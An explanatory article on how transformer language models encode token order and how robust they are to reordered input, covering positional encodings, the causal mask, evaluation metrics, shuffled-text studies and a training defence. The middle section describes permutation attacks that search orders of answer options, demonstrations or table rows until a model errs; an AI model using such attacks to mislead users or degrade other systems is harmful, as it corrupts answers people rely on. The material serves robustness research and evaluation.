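# Robustness of transformer language models to reordered input: attacks on token order and defences against them

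## How a transformer knows the order of its input

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Almost all large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Attention Is All You Need* for machine translation.

Shuffling the words of a sentence usually changes or destroys its meaning. But much of the input to a model has no natural order, such as the options of a multiple-choice question, search results or the rows of a table. Each ordering of the same items is a permutation, and k items have k! permutations, so four answer options can appear in 24 orders. The correct option is the same in all 24, but a model's answer can change with the order. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues,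 2024) gives the example of a question that Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, answers correctly with the options in their published order and incorrectly when they are reversed. Models also sometimes fail in the opposite way, by keeping the same answer after a shuffle has destroyed the meaning of the text.

Attention, the central operation of a transformer, does not by itself take the order of tokens into account. Two additions supply this information. A positional encoding is a signal that marks each token's position, and a causal mask is a rule that lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

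### Attention is a weighted sum

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The same token gets the same embedding wherever it occurs. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. An attention step moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward step applies the same small network to each token's vector separately. A transformer can therefore relate tokens to one another only through attention.

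For attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys exist to be compared. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key is a score for how relevant token j is to token i. The value holds the content that token j passes on. In symbols, with d the length of a key:

score: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

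weight: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

output: oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The middle line is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The scores are divided by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are very small, which slows training. Vaswani and colleagues write all three lines as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the matrices Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all tokens. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer.

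Suppose a token reads two context tokens, A and B. (To read a token here means to give its value some weight.) Let A's score be ln 3 and B's score be 0. The exponentials are 3 and 1, so the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. Let the values be single numbers, 4 for A and 8 for B. The output is 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 8 = 5. Now put B before A. Nothing in the formula refers to the place of a token, so A still has the score ln 3 and B still has 0, and the sum is 1/4 × 8 + 3/4 × 4 = 5. McIlroy-Young and colleagues put the reason in a word: addition is commutative. (Computers round as they add, so real hardware can return very slightly different sums for different orders. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, had to run their order-blind models at higher numerical precision to get exactly equal outputs.)

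### Equivariance and invariance

A function of a list is permutation-invariant if reordering the items does not change its output, as when summing a column of numbers. It is permutation-equivariant if reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else, as when doubling every number in the column.

Attention without position information is equivariant. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, and let P be a matrix that reorders those rows. Replacing X with PX reorders both the rows and the columns of the score matrix S, which becomes PSPᵀ. The softmax works along each row, so the weights A become PAPᵀ. The values V become PV. The output is therefore PAPᵀPV, and because PᵀP is the identity matrix, this equals PAV, which is the original output AV with its rows reordered.

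A stack of equivariant layers is also equivariant. If f and g are both equivariant, then f(g(PX)) = f(P g(X)) = P f(g(X)). So after any number of layers, reordering the input only reorders the output vectors in the same way. If the last step then averages those vectors, or combines them in any other way that ignores their order, the result doesn't depend on P, and the whole network is invariant. Egressy and Stühmer base their own guarantee on this argument.

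A model that writes text usually predicts the next token from the final token's vector alone. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) states that in unmasked attention, the output at one position does not depend on how the tokens at the other positions are arranged. Reordering the earlier tokens therefore leaves the prediction unchanged, as long as the final token stays in place.

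*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model with no information about token order could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". It would be a bag-of-words model, which represents only which tokens occur and how often.

### Positional encodings

The obvious fix is to give the network each token's position. The software assigns every token an integer, its position number, and computes a signal from it. Position encodings differ in how they use this number.

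An absolute encoding adds a position vector to each token's embedding. The token at position i enters the first layer as eᵢ + pᵢ, where eᵢ depends on the token and pᵢ only on the position. Vaswani and colleagues built pᵢ from sines and cosines of different wavelengths. They also tried learning one vector per position during training and got nearly identical results. However, a model that learned vectors for 1,000 positions has none for the 1,001st. OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT use learned vectors, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

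*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) multiplies out the attention score, which shows how the added vector affects it. The product of (eᵢ + pᵢ) and (eⱼ + pⱼ), with the query and key matrices in between, has four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Swapping A and B leaves the token-with-token terms unchanged but changes the mixed ones. The position-with-position term contains no tokens, so it can raise the score of whatever is in a certain slot, which is one way a preference for that slot can arise regardless of content.

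Most open models now use rotary encoding (RoPE) instead; the same table lists Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, just before the dot product, and adds nothing to the embeddings. With two-dimensional vectors and an angle θ per position, the query at position i rotates by iθ and the key at position j by jθ. A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, so rotating both by the same amount does not change it. The positions therefore affect the dot product only through the difference in rotation, (i − j)θ. If R(i) is the rotation at position i, then R(i)ᵀR(j) = R(j − i). Real queries and keys have many dimensions, which rotary encoding splits into pairs. Each pair has its own angle per position, so some pairs rotate quickly from one token to the next and others hardly at all.

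Suppose a query at position 3 reads A at position 1 and B at position 2. All three vectors are (1, 0) before rotation, θ is 60 degrees, and we leave out the division by √d. Each score is then cos(60° × distance), which gives −0.5 for A at distance 2 and 0.5 for B at distance 1. The weights are about 0.27 and 0.73, so with the earlier values of 4 and 8, the output is about 6.92. Swapping A and B lowers the output to about 5.08. Renumbering the three tokens 101, 102 and 103 in their original order gives 6.92 again, because the distances between them stay the same.

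So with rotary encoding (RoPE), shifting all position numbers equally changes nothing, but swapping two of them does. Egressy and Stühmer describe relative encodings in general, including RoPE, as absolute encodings with this shift symmetry imposed on them. The symmetry applies only to the position numbers, though. Adding a paragraph above a question not only shifts the question's tokens but also gives them new text to attend to.

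Other relative encodings adjust the attention score directly. ALiBi, which the open model BLOOM uses, subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens. Google's T5 adds a learned bonus or penalty for each distance and treats all very long distances alike. Reordering tokens changes the distances between them, so it changes the scores under these encodings too.

### The causal mask

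Chatbots and most other text generators are decoder-only transformers, which produce one token at a time from left to right. During training, such a model must not have access to the token it is predicting. A causal mask hides every later token by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so later tokens get no weight.

The causal mask prevents each token from attending to later tokens, which also gives the model information about order. Suppose a causal transformer has no positional encoding, and one of its heads gives equal weight to every token it can attend to. The token at position i can attend to i tokens, including itself, so each gets a weight of 1/i. Many models put a special start token at the beginning of every input. If the head assigns that token a value of 1 and every other token a value of 0, its output at position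 i is 1/i, which is 0.5 at position 2 and 0.1 at position 10. The feed-forward step can turn 1/i into i, and from then on each token's vector contains its position. Without the mask, every token would attend to all N tokens, and the output would be the same 1/N at every position.

Kazemnejad and colleagues used this construction to prove that the first layer of a causal transformer can recover absolute positions without positional encoding. They also showed that later layers can recover distances. Once the position is in the vector, the matrices can produce a query that contains (1, −i) and a key that contains (j, 1), whose dot product is j − i. They proved in both cases that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

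Without positional encoding, swapping earlier tokens can affect the last token only from the second masked attention layer onward. Suppose tokens A and B have values 4 and 8, attention weights are equal, there is no start token, and we ignore the last token's attention to itself. In the first layer, the last token averages A and B and gets 6 in either order. The same layer also updates A and B. If A comes first, it attends only to itself and stays at 4, while B attends to both and becomes 6. If B comes first, it stays at 8 and A becomes 6. In the second layer, the last token therefore gets 5 if A comes first and 7 if B does. McIlroy-Young and colleagues make the general point that the mask carries position information when attention layers are stacked.

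Trained causal language models can learn token order without positional encodings. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* that such models stay competitive with standard ones across several datasets and model sizes. They could also predict tokens' approximate absolute positions from the models' internal vectors, and they conjectured that the causal mask lets a model count the tokens before each one. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained small models of about 107 million parameters on tasks that require order information, such as copying and reversing a list of words. The models without positional encodings solved these tasks almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. BERT-style models have no causal mask, since every token attends to every other, so without positional encodings they treat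 the input as an unordered bag of words.

Researchers disagree about what kind of order information the mask supplies. In *Behind RoPE*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that even in a causal transformer with no learned weights, given inputs with no sequential structure, second-layer attention scores depend on position. For any given query, nearer tokens score higher, much as with an ordinary positional encoding. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that they trained without an encoding showed the same pattern more strongly. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) dispute that the mask imitates an encoding, and argue that it favours the beginning of the text, more so with every layer. With two tokens and equal attention weights, the second token's own share of its vector is 1/2 after one layer, 1/4 after two and 1/8 after three, and the rest comes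 from the first token. Their theorem covers networks made of attention alone, without the shortcut connections that carry a token's own vector forward in real models, so the bias towards the beginning is probably weaker in practice.

The two results are more compatible than they seem. Kim and colleagues examine scores within a layer, while Wu and colleagues examine how much of each original token remains after many layers. A preference for nearby tokens in each layer can still add up to a bias towards the start of the input. The difference between the results matters more for predicting which position a model will favour than for robustness, because both imply that the output depends on token order.

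Models with rotary encoding (RoPE) still get information about position from the causal mask. Kim and colleagues found that the mask distorts RoPE's purely distance-based score patterns in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) points to the softmax denominator, which sums over i tokens at position i, so the attention weights depend on absolute position even when the scores do not. Ruscio and colleagues also measured how much absolute position helps explain the attention scores once distance is accounted for. With the mask switched off, this contribution fell to 35% of its original size in Llama-3.2-3B, 12% in Mistral-7B and 9% in Qwen-2.5-3B. The contribution is concentrated in the first few tokens and is small beyond about the 25th. However, these models were trained with the mask on, and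 the study did not link the effect to any change in their answers.

Making a model ignore the order of four answer options therefore requires changing both the position numbers and the causal mask. If the options share the same position numbers but the causal mask stays, tokens in the last option can still attend to the other three options, while tokens in the first can attend to none of the others. Lifting the mask but keeping the position numbers still leaves the options at different distances from the question. Defences that come with a proof of order-independence change both the encoding and the mask, whether they alter an already trained model or fine-tune one to process parts of its input as sets.

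## Which reorderings should matter, and how robustness to them is measured

A reordering is meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged, and a model should give the same answer after it. If a reordering changes the correct answer, the model's answer should change too. For example, when "dog bites man" becomes "man bites dog", the answer to "Who was bitten?" should change from the man to the dog.

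A model should ignore reorderings that leave the correct answer unchanged and respond to those that change it, and these two demands need separate tests. A bag-of-words model looks perfectly robust when a tester shuffles answer options, but it cannot distinguish sentences that differ only in word order. To detect this failure, a tester needs pairs of inputs that contain the same words but have different correct answers, and should give credit only when the model gets both right.

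Whether a reordering preserves meaning depends on the question as well as the text. Shuffling the rows of a table of cities does not change which city is the largest, but it can change which city is in the last row.

### What moves, and who sets the order

| What moves | Should the answer stay the same? | Who usually sets the order |
|---|---|---|
| Letters within a word | Yes, if a reader can still recover the word | The writer of the text |
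| Words within a sentence | Usually not | The writer of the text |
| Answer options | Yes, unless one option refers to another | The author of the test |
| Demonstrations (worked examples in the prompt) | Yes | The user or the application developer |
| Table rows and columns | Yes, unless the question asks about position | Whoever supplies the table |
| Passages, documents and images | Usually, but chronology and ranking can matter | A retrieval system or an application |
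| Position numbers, with the text unchanged | Yes | The serving or training software |

In deployed systems, the end user rarely chooses the order of the input. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026), an audit of 18 models that read both text and images, lists retrieval pipelines, schedulers that run software tools, and clinical and consumer interfaces as the usual sources of that order. These orders are not designed to break the model, so the relevant measure is how often the answer would have differed under another ordinary order.

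When there is an attacker, the order that matters is the most damaging one they can produce. How much they can do depends on their role. Someone who publishes a document can arrange the text inside it, but can only influence where a search engine ranks it. Someone inside the serving system can alter position numbers without visibly changing the text. *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious user who reorders the demonstrations in a prompt, which a model provider would struggle to notice because the content is intact. That scenario is a little unrealistic, since such a user mostly spoils their own answers. It is more realistic when one person supplies the demonstrations and another relies on the output.

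Most searches for a damaging order also assume a well-informed attacker. *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (Zong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tries one order of the answer options after another until the model gets the question wrong, which requires the answer key. The main attack in *The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reorders tables and needs both the reference answer and access to the model's gradients. A variant drops the reference answer and pushes the output away from what the model wrote for the original table. Dong and colleagues present their attack as a worst-case diagnostic rather than a method attackers could use anywhere, and that is a sensible way to read most worst-case results.

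### Hard cases

Dong and colleagues allow any order of a table's columns and data rows, as long as the header row stays first. Even a table with eight data rows and eight columns has 8! × 8!, or about 1.6 billion, layouts. They exclude questions about the first or last row, which they found by searching for keywords such as "first", "last" and "top" and checking the matches by hand. This removed 3.0% of the questions in WTQ, 0% in TATQA and 0.6% in FeTaQA, three standard sets of questions about tables. The manual check matters because a question such as "who was the first president?" contains a keyword but doesn't depend on the layout. Layout-dependent questions that the search misses are harder to catch, such as "Who is listed below Smith?", which contains none of those three words.

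Answer options can refer to each other. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a benchmark of Portuguese law, has 18 questions with options such as "none of the above" or "both options a) and b) are possible". *LegalBench.PT* left a question in its original order if any option cited another by letter. If the last option was "all of the above" or "none of the above", it kept that option last and shuffled the rest.

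Order-dependent questions can make up most of an image benchmark. Paruchuri and colleagues excluded every item whose question or options referred to an image by its position. This removed 52 of the 70 items in Mantis-Eval, but only 5 of the 200 in MedFrameQA, a set of medical questions. Without this filter, a model that correctly changed its answer about "the second image" after reordering would have counted as unstable. The excluded share ranges from 0% to 74% across the five datasets they screened, so a study that reports how often answers flip without describing a filter is hard to interpret.

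Whether a model should ignore the order of ranked search results is more debatable. Paruchuri and colleagues treat that order as irrelevant to the answer, but it reflects the search engine's estimate of relevance, and if two documents disagree, it is reasonable to trust the higher-ranked one. The audit also kept questions whose retrieved documents might not contain the answer, to mirror real retrieval. For those questions, rank may be one of the better hints a model has. The case for requiring the same answer under every ordering is strongest when the documents contain the answer and don't conflict.

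A text can convey the order of events through its wording as well as through the order of its sentences. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) reordered the sentences of school-level maths problems to build a benchmark called R-GSM. They dropped problems in which no other order would keep the answer, such as those that only narrate a series of events, and checked by hand that the answers to the remaining 220 had not changed. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it into $5 bills. The reordered version mentions the loss last but still says that it happened "while getting home". The correct answer is therefore still 240 bills, but a model that subtracts the 10 bills at the end gets 290.

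That reordering preserves the answer but makes the problem harder, probably for people too. The way orders were chosen adds to the difficulty, because a script sped up the work by trying alternative orders until a model failed, and the annotators could adopt that order if it kept the answer. A drop in accuracy on R-GSM is therefore closer to a worst case than to the effect of a random shuffle.

The premises of a proof are the clearest example in logic of input whose order should not matter. From "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A is true", it follows that C is true, whatever order the three appear in. People still prefer premises in the order the proof uses them, and every model that Chen, Chi and colleagues tested was more accurate with that order. They graded orders by Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of rules with their order in the proof. τ is 1 if all pairs are in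 proof order, −1 if all are reversed, and around 0 for a thorough shuffle. It can therefore be used to measure how far an order can depart from the proof's before accuracy falls.

Even ordinary answer options can have a helpful order. MMLU is a widely used set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) found that over 95% of it listed the options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Guidelines for writing exams recommend this because a random order can needlessly hinder weaker students. So when accuracy falls after a shuffle, part of the fall may come from losing a helpful order rather than from the model's preference for certain answer positions. Comparing several random orders with one another avoids most of this problem.

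### Accuracy, flips and attack success

Suppose a tester asks each question under K different orders. Let cⱼ be 1 if the answer under order j is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a single question:

average accuracy: (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) / K

worst-case accuracy: c₁ × c₂ × … × c_K

best-case accuracy: 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) … (1 − c_K)

flip: 1 if at least two of the K answers differ, otherwise 0

The mean of each over all questions gives the score for the whole test, and the mean of the last is the flip rate. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025) collected these formulas in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* and explained why average accuracy is not enough. An average of 0.5 can come from a model that gets the same half of the questions right in every order, which gives a worst-case accuracy of 0.5. It can also come from a model that gets every question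 right in only half of the orders, which gives a worst-case accuracy of 0.

Flip rate measures how often a model's answer changes when the input is reordered, whether or not the answer is correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every order has a flip rate and a worst-case accuracy of zero. If it switches between two wrong answers instead, its flip rate rises but its accuracy stays the same. Flip rate is the natural measure when the right answer is unknown, as in most real use.

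A flip must be counted only when the content of an answer changes. If "Paris" moves from slot A to slot C and the model's answer moves from A to C, the model has still chosen Paris, so Paruchuri and colleagues convert each letter back to the option it stood for. Free-form answers are harder to compare because models rarely phrase an answer the same way twice. In the group's tests with mixed text and images, the wording changed on 81% to 99% of items, so the researchers used another language model to judge whether the meaning had also changed.

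Attack success rate suits outputs with a graded score. Chen, Shen and colleagues compare a sample's average score over all orders, μ, with its score under the attacker's order, ω, and count the attack as a success if the relative drop, (μ − ω)/μ, is at least some threshold δ. If a model's output scores 0.40 on average and 0.18 under attack, the relative drop is 55%, which is a success at δ = 50% but not at δ = 60%. The threshold has no effect when answers are either right or wrong and the attacker finds the worst order, because any question the model gets right in some orders and wrong in others has ω = 0 and a relative drop of 100%. In this case, the success rate equals best-case minus worst-case accuracy, which Goliakova and colleagues call the sensitivity gap.

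All of these extreme measures depend on the number of orders tested. If a model answers correctly with probability 0.95 under each order, independently of the others, it answers correctly under all of 4 orders with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%, and under all 24 orders of four options with probability 0.95²⁴, or 29%. Five options have 120 orders, which lowers the probability to 0.2%. To answer correctly under all 24 orders 95% of the time, the model would need to be right 99.8% of the time under each.

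Real errors are not independent. If a model gets the same 5% of questions wrong in every order, its average and worst-case accuracy are both 95%. If it fails in exactly one of the 24 orders on every question, its average accuracy is 95.8% and its worst-case accuracy is zero. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to worst-case accuracy, and a low worst-case figure can come from rare failures spread over many questions. Worst-case accuracies and flip rates are comparable only between tests with the same number of orders, as Paruchuri and colleagues note about their own choice of six.

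Testing all orders takes a lot of compute, so many studies use a subset. A popular choice is the cyclic set, ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, which puts each option in each slot once. *MMBench* (2023), a benchmark for models that read images, uses this set in a procedure called CircularEval, which gives credit only if the model answers correctly in every order. But rotation leaves each option with the same neighbours, so the cyclic set can miss failures that depend on how the wrong options are arranged around the right one.

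Goliakova and colleagues ran every order for 10 models of under 10 billion parameters on 17 tasks and checked how well measures that use fewer orders predicted the full flip rate. Flip rate and worst-case accuracy over the cyclic orders each explained more than 90% of its variation. Flip rate over two random orders explained much less. A handful of orders is therefore enough to rank models, but it overstates their robustness, because extra orders can only reveal more flips. An attack that searches for the worst order instead of trying them all can also overstate robustness, because it may miss that order.

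### Separating order from noise

Some models give different answers to the same prompt. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most probable token, commercial services do not always give the same answer. A flip rate measured on such a model includes both changes caused by reordering and changes that would have happened anyway.

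Paruchuri and colleagues estimate the noise with a same-order control. They send the identical prompt six times, compute a flip rate from those six answers, and subtract it:

Δ = flip rate over six orders − flip rate over six identical runs

On MedFrameQA at temperature 0, Google's Gemini-Pro 3.1 changed its answer on 10% of items when the order changed and on 3% when the input stayed the same, so Δ is 7 percentage points. For the smaller Gemini-Flash 3 the rates were 14% and 10%, so most of its apparent sensitivity to order could have arisen without any reordering.

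The subtraction is approximate and tends to understate the effect of order when noise is high, because an item that noise has already flipped can't flip again. If noise and order each flipped half of all items independently, 75% would flip in total, and Δ would be 25 points rather than 50. This may explain why Δ for answer options fell by more than half when Paruchuri and colleagues raised Gemini's temperature above 0. They do not consider Δ stable at temperatures of 0.7 and above.

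The control matters most for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Zong et al. and Goliakova et al. avoid random sampling by taking the option letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer.

### What chance means in the worst case

Zong and colleagues report that reordering pushes many models below random chance, which they set at 25% for four options, 33% for three and 50% for two. Those are the scores of a guesser who sees each question in one order. Their models had to be right in every order, and under that rule most guessers do far worse:

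| Guesser | Worst-case accuracy, four options (24 orders) | Worst-case accuracy, two options (2 orders) |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks slot A | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses afresh each time | Practically 0% | 25% |
| Picks one option's content at random and sticks to it | 25% | 50% |

All three guessers have the same average accuracy, 25% with four options and 50% with two. Only the guesser who picks the same answer content in every order keeps that score in the worst case, and that guesser is perfectly robust to order. A worst-case score below 25% on four-option questions therefore doesn't show that a model is worse than guessing. A gap between average and worst-case accuracy shows that order matters. A low worst-case score alone doesn't, because a model that gives the same wrong answers in every order also scores low.

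Other benchmarks adjust the baseline to the scoring rule. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) gives credit for some groups of linked questions only if every answer is right, so the chance of guessing four yes-or-no answers is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Changes of this kind cut its average guessing score from 22.47% to 2.89%. *MMBench* introduced CircularEval partly to remove the 25% that guessing earns. When OpenFlamingo v2 dropped from 36.7% to 2.6% under CircularEval, the paper described its performance as random-level, not worse than random.

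The same issue arises in reverse when researchers try many prompts and report the best. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) argue that the best of t prompts should be compared with the best of t random guessers. For 10 prompts and 100 two-option questions, that raises the chance level from 50% to 57.5%. In general, the guesser must go through the same selection as the model. Worst-case accuracy uses an unusually harsh selection because it picks the worst order separately for each question. If a tester had to use the same one of the 24 orders for all 1,000 questions in a test, someone who guessed again under each order would still score about 22% in the worst one.

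A more useful baseline takes into account the model's own accuracy. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers in any order and guesses the rest at random, guessing again each time the order changes. With four options, its average accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, while its worst-case accuracy is close to k. If its average is 60%, k is 47%, so a fall from 60% to 47% could come entirely from losing lucky guesses. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues use a milder version of joint scoring, which counts a question only if the model is right in both the original order and a shuffled one. Under this score, the same model would fall from 60% to 50%.

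Llama2-13B, one of the models that Zong and colleagues call worse than chance, scored 52% on MMLU with the answer options in their original order. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, that score implies it knew about 36% of the answers, but its worst-case accuracy across orderings was 18%. The 36% is a crude estimate, since a model can rule out two options without knowing the answer. Still, the gap between 36% and 18% is better evidence of harm from reordering than the comparison with the 25% expected from guessing.

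## Scrambled text that models answer as if it were intact

In most studies of word shuffling, researchers reorder the words of a sentence so that it loses or changes its meaning, then check whether the model still gives its original answer.

The early studies used BERT and related models. These models first learn to fill in hidden words across a large body of text, a phase called pretraining. Researchers then fine-tune them, or train them further, on labelled examples of one task, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

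### Shuffled words on GLUE

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on six two-answer tasks from GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. They kept only examples that a classifier had got right, balanced the two answers, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. Accuracy before shuffling was therefore 100%, and a classifier that gave the same answer to every shuffled input would score 50%.

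| Task | Question for the model | Still correct after shuffling all words | Still correct after swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 51% | 72% |
| RTE | Does the first text imply the second? | 76% | 86% |
| QQP | Do these two questions ask the same thing? | 83% | 87% |
| MRPC | Do these two sentences say the same thing? | 84% | 97% |
| SST-2 | Is this film review positive? | 84% | 98% |
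| QNLI | Does this passage answer the question? | 89% | 94% |

On every task except CoLA, 75% to 90% of correct answers stayed the same after the full shuffle, and the classifiers' average confidence fell by only about two percentage points. To compare tasks, Pham and colleagues define word-order sensitivity as (100 − p)/(100 − 50), where p is the accuracy after shuffling. It is 0 if no answer changes and 1 if accuracy falls to chance. Sensitivity is 0.99 for CoLA and 0.21 for QNLI.

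The group attributes this to the classifiers using shortcuts that don't depend on word order. For film reviews, the shortcut is a keyword. The group took reviews that a classifier got right under five different shuffles and found the most influential word in each with LIME, a tool that hides words at random and records how the prediction changes. The review was positive every time a sentiment dictionary listed that word as positive, and negative 94% of the time when the dictionary listed it as negative. The group estimates that a single word is enough to classify at least 60% of the SST-2 examples.

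When classifying pairs of texts, models use word overlap as a shortcut. In a RoBERTa-based QNLI classifier, 15 of the 144 attention heads matched similar words in the question and the passage, regardless of position. Switching off these 15 heads cut accuracy from 100% to 76%, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97%.

Pham and colleagues argue that a model with real understanding would reject a shuffled sentence or guess at random. That standard seems too strict for sentiment classification. A person who saw "thrilling" in a shuffled film review would also guess that the review was positive, and would usually be right.

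The noun swaps are a fairer test, because the new sentence is still grammatical but often means something different. One swap turns "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The QQP classifiers kept 87% of their correct answers after the swaps. Half of the pairs were duplicates, so even if every lost answer came from that half, the classifiers still labelled about 74% of the duplicates as duplicates. Some swaps preserve the meaning, but probably fewer than 74% of them.

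### Pretraining on shuffled text

These classifiers had all learned from normal text before their input was shuffled. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) shuffled the pretraining text itself. They pretrained 125-million-parameter RoBERTa models on books and Wikipedia with every word of each sentence moved to a new position, then fine-tuned the models on normal text.

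The model trained on shuffled text scored on average only 3.3 points below a normally trained one across GLUE and PAWS, leaving out CoLA, where results varied widely between runs. PAWS tests whether a model can tell if two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases, and its designers built it to require word order. Even so, the shuffled model scored 89.7% on PAWS, against 94.5% for the normal one. When the group shuffled blocks of up to four words instead of single words, the average gap shrank to 1.3 points.

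Shuffling the words within a sentence preserves which words occur together. To test whether this mattered, Sinha and colleagues trained another model on words drawn at random according to their overall frequency, which removes information about co-occurrence. This model scored 18 points below the normal one. They concluded that most of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning which words occur together rather than from learning grammar.

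The models could still have learned any word order they needed from the fine-tuning data, so the group also shuffled the fine-tuning examples and tested on normal text. Accuracy barely fell on QQP and QNLI, which suggests that these tasks hardly depend on word order. It fell noticeably on the other tasks, most of all on CoLA, RTE and PAWS, so the models had been learning some word order during fine-tuning.

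The model pretrained on shuffled text clearly did worse on tests of grammar without fine-tuning. In one test, a model had to give the correct verb form a higher probability, such as "are" over "is" after "the keys to the cabinet". The normal model was right 91% of the time and the shuffled model 59%, where guessing gives 50%.

A model with no positional encoding, which cannot use word order at all, did far worse than the shuffled model and scored only 57% on PAWS. If the shuffled text contained no useful order, it is odd that position information helped so much.

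Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that the shuffled text had kept some of its original order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. A word that became three tokens therefore kept those tokens adjacent and in order, so training still rewarded the model for learning which positions are next to each other. A random shuffle of a short sentence also often leaves some neighbouring words together.

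Sentence length also gives models information about order, even when the text is shuffled after it is split into tokens. Some words, such as "thank" in "thank you", are more common in short sentences, so the words in a sentence are a clue to where it ends. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this with small models trained on randomly drawn words. The positional encodings showed a pattern only when short and long sentences had different word frequencies.

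The shuffled model had learned something about normal word order. A simple classifier using its internal vectors correctly identified which of two words came first in a normal sentence 65% to 72% of the time, depending on the amount of training data. Accuracy was about 81% for the normal model and close to 50% for the one without positional encodings. These tests don't show how much of the shuffled model's GLUE score came from the leaks, because the small models were not meant for fine-tuning.

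### Whether the fault lies with the models or the tests

Ravishankar and colleagues also tested the shuffled model on harder tasks. On two of them it lost only 1.75 points on average, but on a larger group, which included yes-or-no reading questions and Winograd schemas, it lost 8.1. A Winograd schema asks what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Sid and Mark are equally likely to explain things, so only the word order shows which of them did. Two of the tasks with the largest losses came from datasets whose designers had filtered out examples that a model could solve from superficial cues.

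Much of the GLUE result therefore reflects the benchmark. The three types of model that were insensitive to shuffling on QNLI fell to chance on CoLA, so they can detect a scrambled sentence when doing so helps with the task. Their internal vectors also change with word order. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compares BERT's averaged vectors for original and shuffled text by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity was 0.89 after shuffling blocks of eight words and 0.72 after shuffling single words.

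Pham and colleagues give another reason to blame the benchmark. They trained RoBERTa to detect sentences with two words swapped, then fine-tuned it on each GLUE task. Word-order sensitivity rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Average accuracy on normal text rose by one point on RTE and changed by less than 0.3 points on the other four tasks. If those four tasks depended much on word order, the extra sensitivity should have raised accuracy more.

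A classifier that learns to match words during fine-tuning on an easy benchmark will keep doing so in use, where word order can change the answer. For example, "the bank sued the customer" and "the customer sued the bank" need different answers. HANS, a test set built to detect this problem, contains pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. One such pair is "the judge near the lawyer slept" and "the lawyer slept". On pairs like this one, where the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, a BERT classifier fine-tuned in the usual way was right 0.6% of the time.

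### Training a model to reject shuffled text

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, report that HANS result and propose a remedy. Forced Invalidation adds a shuffled copy of each training example and labels it "invalid", which becomes an extra answer the model can choose. The copies are split equally between shuffles of single words, pairs of words and groups of three. Training is otherwise unchanged.

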